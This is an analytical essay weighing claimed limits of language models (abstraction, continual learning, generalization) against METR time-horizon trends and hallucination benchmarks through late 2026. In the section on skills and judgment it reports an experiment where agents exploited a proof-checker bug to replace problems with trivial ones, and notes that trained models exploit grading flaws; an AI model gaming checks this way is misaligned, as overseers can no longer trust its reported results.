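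The report illustrates this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that this model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism. That sounds right, but no single person could have done it either. It took many people several centuries of work, including experiments, so the comparison should be between that scientific community and a large community of models that can run experiments.

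Mathematics is one test of whether language models have built-in limits, and the results changed quickly during 2026. In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers noted that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples, not proofs. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) also reasoned that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they were fast enough that they would already have produced many more results. He expected his observations to become outdated quickly, and they did. On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once. On November 23, three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the 1970s.

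The best evidence that AI can produce a new concept, and not only solve old problems with existing ones, is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the paper on the night of its release. In messages that her husband published in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". (A code here is a way of writing down an answer so that a few spot checks will reveal errors.) The same release included a faster way to multiply matrices that, according to Aaronson, takes a completely different approach from earlier methods.

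Others see the models' results as recombinations of existing ideas. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, points to a September 2026 breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Marcus notes that the Riemann proof would fill 250,000 pages and that nobody has yet drawn a new technique or concept from it. That may be because nobody has had time. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to distill its ideas. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something people cannot understand is not a proof. Their objection is about what mathematics is for and doesn't bear on whether a model found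 something new.

Moshkovitz's reading is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only rearrange what people have already thought of. Human mathematicians also build new objects out of old ones, and a definition of "new concept" strict enough to exclude that code would exclude most of their work too. But the proofs leave two parts of the argument unanswered. They don't test whether a model could discover something like force from raw measurements, because mathematics needs no observation of the physical world. People also chose the problems. For example, AI settled a conjecture about quantum computing in November that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 (Aaronson (2026), *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The computer scientist Mark Braverman thinks deciding which mathematics matters is the part that people should keep for themselves (Braverman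 (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*).

The abstraction barrier, if it exists, would limit scientific discovery and superintelligence, but it would do little to protect office jobs. Accountants and most lawyers, analysts and administrators apply concepts that other people worked out long ago. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier could cap a single AI system at about human level, but a system at that level could still do a human's office job.

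### Learning on the job

The argument about learning was about white-collar work from the start. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his show. The models did many of the tasks passably on the first attempt but never got better. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then giving the next beginner written notes on what went wrong. He argued that employees are valuable mostly because they build up context and learn from their failures. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

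Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a more fundamental version of the case in an interview with Patel that September. He argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world that would reveal their errors. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to replace language models. His argument concerns intelligence in general and does not directly address Patel's question of whether a firm can stop employing somebody.

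Developers still train a model and then freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Genewein and colleagues list learning beyond the length of a single context (the text a model can take into account at once) as a large open problem. The obvious remedy, further training on each day's work, causes catastrophic forgetting, in which changing the weights to store a new lesson damages older ones. In a 2025 MIT experiment called SEAL, a model wrote its own study notes on a passage and then trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

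Most current work avoids the problem by storing the lessons outside the model. An agent can keep notes, save a procedure that worked, and look both up next time. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which has made people more capable through books and tools without changing their genes. They also describe newer designs in which doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation, whereas in the standard design it roughly quadruples the computation needed to relate parts of the text to one another. An agent using these newer designs could keep a much longer history in view. They see this work as evolving the present design rather than replacing it.

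Notes are more useful than Patel's saxophone comparison suggests, because every copy of an agent can read them at once, while each new employee has to learn the job again. But notes capture only what somebody can put into words, and they have to be correct. Ding and Wang argue that the hard part of these self-improving agents is the signal that determines which lessons to keep. An agent that records "this client prefers short reports" after one impatient email may spend a year sending reports that the client finds too short.

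Of the proposed limits, the lack of continual learning bears most directly on office work, though it affects some jobs more than others. Processing standard insurance claims requires knowing a rulebook, which an AI agent can read in seconds. But a long-serving office manager knows things nobody has written down, such as which supplier will deliver early if asked. If continual learning stayed unsolved, experienced staff would be harder for AI to replace than juniors, which fits early signs of weaker hiring among young workers.

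### Skills that don't carry over to judgment

Because reinforcement learning works most easily on tasks whose results can be checked, a model doing other work has to rely on what it learned from human writing and on whatever carries over from the tasks it practiced. The critics claim that little carries over to other work.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that models generalize much worse than people do, and that the field needs new research ideas as well as larger computers. He compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who practices for only 100 hours does nearly as well, he said, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever is often quoted as a sceptic of scaling, but he added a few days later that scaling the current approach would keep producing improvements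 and would not stall, though something important would still be missing.

The mathematical results support the first half of the argument, that models become extraordinarily good at what they can check. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean and draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over years. Marcus points out that this kind of formal checking is hard to achieve elsewhere, and quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or get a corporate tax return right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, is far more alarmed than Marcus but draws almost the same boundary. He expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", as quoted in Zvi (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann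 Hypothesis*, and stresses that this includes AI research itself.

The Unique Games paper is a small natural experiment on the second half. Lean could check its logic, but no program checked whether it was clear. Moshkovitz found it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, and found its citations often irrelevant. The critics would predict this pattern, though one reader's verdict on a single paper proves little, and OpenAI may not have tried to make the paper readable. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) report that models can produce a decent research result within an hour with little or no human help, and they want mathematicians to concentrate on judgment, vision and communication instead.

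Developers can make more kinds of work checkable, such as memos, by having experts or other models grade them against a list of criteria. But with intensive training, models learn to exploit the flaws in any grading scheme. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents protested and tried to alert the organizers. If agents can cheat a proof checker, they will find it even easier to satisfy a checklist for good legal advice without giving good advice.

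Ding and Wang argue that agents should learn from business outcomes such as payments that clear, shipments that arrive and products that meet their specifications. These signals are harder to fake than a grade, but they can be slow and ambiguous. For example, a firm may need a year to find out whether a hire was good, and it never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

If this argument is right, the limit would therefore affect some office work much more than the rest. Software can largely check the results of programming, bookkeeping, payroll and data processing, so models can be trained on these tasks with the same kind of training that worked in mathematics. Hiring, negotiation and management don't have results that can be checked this way. Many occupations combine both kinds of work. For example, an accountant's software can confirm that the books balance, but the accountant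 still has to decide whether to believe a client's explanation for a missing invoice.

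## Measured trends in capability

If an inherent limit were already holding language models back, their results on hard tasks should be levelling off. The most closely watched record of those results comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, then estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

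### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Working out the rules for converting data from examples and writing a program to apply them takes 56 minutes, and making a trading-strategy testing program run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

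METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. If the factor is five, *k* is about 0.86, and a model with a 15-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 95% of half-hour tasks. The 95% figure is an extrapolation, because METR has too few tasks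 to measure reliability that high.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when OpenAI released it, but its reliability varied from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An employer who could identify the tasks it always completes could safely hand those over.

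METR cautions on the same page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of somebody's job. It measures task length by timing people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix a problem than the staff who maintained the code. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. The tasks used to measure horizons also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most office work.

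### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite with one of 228 tasks, and many of the estimates changed.

| Model | Released | Horizon, 170 tasks | Horizon, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
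| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | above 16 hours |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. In March, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gave the figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but she does not take it literally. The new suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. Once a model passes nearly every task, METR can't tell from the data at what task length its success rate would fall to half. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated",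 and when METR added Mythos Preview in May, it marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. A reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The change of task suite affected the doubling time more, cutting the estimate from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023.

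However, a doubling may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress from GPT-4 to early 2025 look more impressive than it was. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, though, and frontier models have since passed that range and doubled faster, whereas in a plateau the doubling would slow.

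### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR replaced its outdated task suite with one that has much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

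Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had already estimated the same rate, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Ord expected a mild slowdown in 2026 for much the same reason. METR's new figure shows no sign of a slowdown so far, but 2027 will be the better test of both predictions.

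Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. This is consistent with the staff's judgment only if METR's bar is lower than being useful to its staff.

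These results match the argument that models trained on verifiable tasks do not gain judgment at the same rate, but low performance does not by itself show slow improvement. If AI's horizon on judgment-heavy work were one-sixteenth of its horizon on software and doubled equally fast, it would be only four doublings behind, or a little over 14 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length but improved at similar rates on both. It is unclear whether this still holds, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

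Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind the trend in METR's chart. He compared horizons extrapolated from that chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

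Part of that gap may come from OpenAI and METR estimating task times for different kinds of workers. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the project, adjusting for that difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam's horizons are also projections from scores on other tests, not METR measurements. The slower growth is harder to explain in these ways, but the evidence for it is four months of data from one company.

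### Has the curve already turned?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) makes the most direct statistical case for a plateau. It reanalyzes METR's data by fitting a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to 15 leading models from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025, which would mean the slowdown began eight months before the paper was published.

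A sigmoid's inflection point is at exactly half its ceiling, so an inflection in early June 2025 implies a specific ceiling. On the 170-task suite, METR estimated a time horizon of 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling when METR published its estimate of 289 minutes on the same suite in December 2025. This was weak evidence by itself, because the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR measured later models only on the 228-task suite, which tends to give longer horizons. It raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, for o3 by 29% and for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the full 55% brings it to about 310 minutes, or 5.2 hours. Progress did not start to slow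 in June 2025, because later models exceed even this adjusted ceiling. Opus 4.6's estimate is more than twice as high, and the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is still slightly above the ceiling. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least three times the adjusted ceiling, while a 40-hour working week is nearly eight times the ceiling.

The sigmoid had looked good because of how Ge and colleagues measured its fit. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, while the exponential missed by about 18. But squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 60, yet would add only about 4 to the total squared error. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by just 5% would add about 75. The curve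 with the lowest squared error therefore follows the last few models closely, and those models happened to lie near a straight line, as the middle of a sigmoid does.

METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a given factor counts the same for every model. In natural logarithms, the miss on GPT-2 would add about 17 to the total error and the miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about 0.002. Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in each estimate is roughly proportional to its size. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, more than a factor of two on either side of the 173-minute estimate, so a curve that comes within a few minutes of that estimate is mostly fitting noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the errors is not quite fair, and say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are.

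METR rejects sigmoid fits because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The same resemblance limits METR's own case, because even an excellent exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling that models have not yet come near.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting second model:

horizon = c × B × (1 + g × R)

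*B* is the base model's capability, *R* is the contribution of reasoning training, and *c* and *g* are constants. For models without such training, *R* is zero. Both *B* and *R* follow sigmoids over time. Because they are multiplied, total capability can keep rising if reasoning takes off as the base model's gains slow. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last sigmoid passes its inflection point.

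Suppose three inventions arrive two years apart and each eventually makes models ten times as capable. Capability rises a thousandfold over six years, and on a chart the rise looks much like steady exponential growth. Without a fourth invention, the growth then stops, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier data.

The fitted model put the inflection point for base capability at November 21, 2024, and the one for reasoning at June 6, 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's finding in November that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months contradicts that timing. A defender could add a third sigmoid for whatever has driven progress since, but a model that can always gain another sigmoid is hard to refute. The more general point behind the model still holds: METR's exponential describes a run of successful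 innovations, and it will last only as long as developers keep finding new ones.

### Capability indexes and worn-out tests

Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the units. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis points out that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. In METR's formula, for example, a model's success depends on the logarithm of its time horizon. If that logarithm rises by the same amount every year, ability grows linearly while the horizon keeps doubling. The same progress can therefore look steady on one chart and explosive on another, but a plateau would flatten both.

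The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, uses the straight-line kind of scale. It uses a method from educational testing to combine models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI). The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same set of scores. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks through other models tested on both. Nguyen and Fithian note the drawback that the index's points don't correspond to anything outside it, such as hours of work.

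According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of the index, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI then reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 in November. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The five-point gain took about two months, whereas at the earlier rate it would have taken more than four. One pair of releases is limited evidence, but a plateau should have made the gain slower than the earlier rate.

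METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

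The acceleration may also be narrower than an index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, though the test has only a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. A high score also doesn't guarantee good performance at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the index's top two models both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

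Individual benchmarks now wear out within months. FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. At its launch in July 2025 the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be much harder to prepare for. It puts models in small interactive worlds without telling them the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when the testers used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.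 These scores weaken the claim that language models can handle only what resembles their training data. The 30-point difference between the two setups shows how much the software around a model can affect its performance, so a business that sets up a model badly may get much worse results than the model is capable of.

Fast saturation makes a plateau harder to detect. METR's suite has to contain tasks that models still fail, and somebody has to time people on them. A single attempt at a month-long task costs a month of a professional's wages, and METR prefers to time several people per task. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, models will go from week-long to month-long tasks in about eight months. A slowdown beyond that point could go unnoticed for some time because nobody has a test with long enough tasks to show it.

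### What happened after earlier claims of a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters the same month that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. Within weeks OpenAI announced o3, the model that changed Chollet's mind about whether AI could solve unfamiliar problems. On METR's original suite, o3's time horizon was about ten times that of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that had not been trained to reason at length.

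The reports about pretraining may still have been right. Ge and colleagues' second model puts the turning point for base models in that same month, an estimate based only on METR's time horizons. But it was a mistake to treat pretraining as the whole training process. Developers had barely begun to scale up reinforcement learning and longer thinking, which soon made up for any slowdown in pretraining.

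GPT-5's release in August 2025 prompted a second round of doubt about AI progress. After more than two years of anticipation, many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had, and Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?" METR measured a moderate gain, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong. One reader there could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon could appear before the end of the year.

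Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the longest horizons that METR measured for models from 2025, at most about twice GPT-5's. A working week is about eleven times GPT-5's horizon on the 228-task suite, and models reached that a little over a year after GPT-5's release. A reader who expected no model to reach a working week in 2025 was therefore right, but anyone who took GPT-5 as the start of a long plateau was badly wrong. A single disappointing release is weak evidence of a plateau, because developers launch models at irregular intervals and give the same name to small and large improvements. A six-month stall across all developers would be stronger evidence. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, it would leave the best model at about a third of the level the trend predicts.

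People who expected faster progress made errors too. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but found that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI takeoff, projected a horizon of four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at that reliability was 25 minutes.

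Forecasters who corrected for this then underestimated progress instead. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, when Opus 4.6 was at roughly 12 hours, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative. The horizon METR reported in November, a working week, is at the very top of Cotra's January range.

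## Hallucination: causes and measured rates

A program can score METR's tasks but not most office work, so a person has to check the AI's output for false statements. Hallucinations slow this checking because they look just like the true statements around them.

### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper, mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains separately why pretraining produces such errors and why later training doesn't remove them.

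Their starting point is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Imagine a quiz about birthdays in which half the proposed answers are valid and half are wrong dates picked at random. A language model can take this quiz because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the rule is to mark an answer "valid" if the model gives it more than 1/364 of the probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

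share of false answers written ≥ 2 × share of quiz mistakes − v/w − d

Here *v* is the number of valid answers to a question, *w* is the number of wrong ones, and *d* is the model's miscalibration, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right. For birthdays, *v* is 2, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid, and *w* is 364. A well-calibrated model that gets 10% of the quiz wrong will therefore write false answers at least 19% of the time.

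The doubling is easiest to see with wrong dates that the model accepts. If it accepts a fifth of the 364 wrong dates, it gives each of those more than 1/364 of the probability, so it will write one of them more than a fifth of the time. Wrong dates are only half the quiz, so these mistakes make up only 10% of it.

Models do well on the quiz when facts follow a pattern, which is why they seldom misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so to get one right, a model has to have seen it. Einstein's appears in the training data many times, while a stranger's may appear once, in an obituary. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the share the data missed, a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues use it to show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least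 about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their exact bound subtracts a correction for chance, which is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and half a point with a billion.

Other hallucinations come from a weak model rather than a missing fact. DeepSeek's model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes words in chunks of several letters. The company's reasoning model spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models should keep reducing these errors, but reasoning can't supply the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in a model's training data.

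Models could still admit when they don't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues blame models' failure to do so on the way developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, which scores 1/365 of a point on average, is a better strategy. Developers who train models to do well on these tests are therefore training them to guess when they don't know.

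Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. That is −1 at 50% confidence, 0 at 75% and 0.6 at 90%, so answering scores better than abstaining only above 75%. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes *t* the break-even confidence. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few specialized hallucination tests won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

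### What the theorems on inevitable hallucination assume

Critics of language models sometimes cite mathematical proofs that hallucination is inevitable. One of the best known is a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the theorem, describes a setting far from ordinary use. The model generates statements without a prompt, and a "fact" is anything that the source of its training documents could contain. By this standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it has any chance of producing a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

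The 2025 paper adds prompts and the option of declining to answer, which brings the theory closer to real use. But the lower bound still applies only to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and the lower bound does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated as an imitation of human text.

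That program would be useless for most jobs, so the practical question is how much less useful a model becomes when it declines to answer. Other theorems cited by Kalai and colleagues show that a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second limitation is acceptable in an accounts assistant, which doesn't need to be able to produce every valid statement.

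Search addresses the missing-fact problem more directly. A client's address or last month's invoice total probably never appeared in the training data, but the model can read it in the firm's files. However, training on ordinary benchmarks still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing, and a model can misread the right document or add up its figures wrongly. None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for an assistant that can search, calculate and decline to answer.

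### Rates for the models of late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced an independent test from the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without searching. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer carries no penalty.

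Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were wrong almost as often as right. Artificial Analysis later reported a top score of 33, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and then one of 44, from GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The October 2026 revision can't explain the rise, because it removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

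The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the net score. The table shows it for the three models that had the most right answers in successive readings during 2026.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
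| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Between the two Fable models, the share of wrong answers fell by half, while the share of questions declined or answered partly right stayed the same. The improvement therefore seems to come from greater knowledge rather than from declining more often. When Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, more than half the time it still gives a wrong answer rather than declining or giving a partly right one. Some of this would follow from Kalai and colleagues' argument, because when a net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%.

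The last column, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is easy to misread because a model can get a low rate by knowing very little and declining to answer nearly every question. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%. In the earlier reading from Artificial Analysis, an even smaller model had the lowest rate, at 1%.

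Gemini 4 Carbon is a more interesting case because it is one of the most capable models in the world. Only 4% of its misses are wrong answers, so it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable's share. But it leaves more questions unanswered. Its net score is no higher than 64, so it answered at most about 65% of questions correctly and declined or only partly answered at least about a third.

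Which of the two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With the 3-point penalty from the grading example, Fable's 79 right and 12 wrong answers per hundred would score 43. Carbon would score higher than that if it got about half the questions right. A firm that cares more about avoiding false statements than about always getting an answer might therefore do better with Carbon, even though it is second on the leaderboard. But Fable might also guess less if told about the higher penalty.

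Developers' own figures are harder to compare. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within about three hours the figure was 2%, and the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the performance of the available models, and it went on changing the metric afterwards. Both versions show a large improvement, but the first makes Astra about three times as reliable as Sol and the second nearly five times. Nor can anyone set 2% beside Fable's 12%, because the questions are different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, tests hallucination in cases that users had flagged, which are unlikely to be typical requests. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

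Tests of faithfulness to a document are closer to office work than tests of memory. In one legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, graders compare each piece of work with its source documents and give no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The benchmark scores the finished work and does not provide a separate hallucination rate.

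### Newer models that did worse

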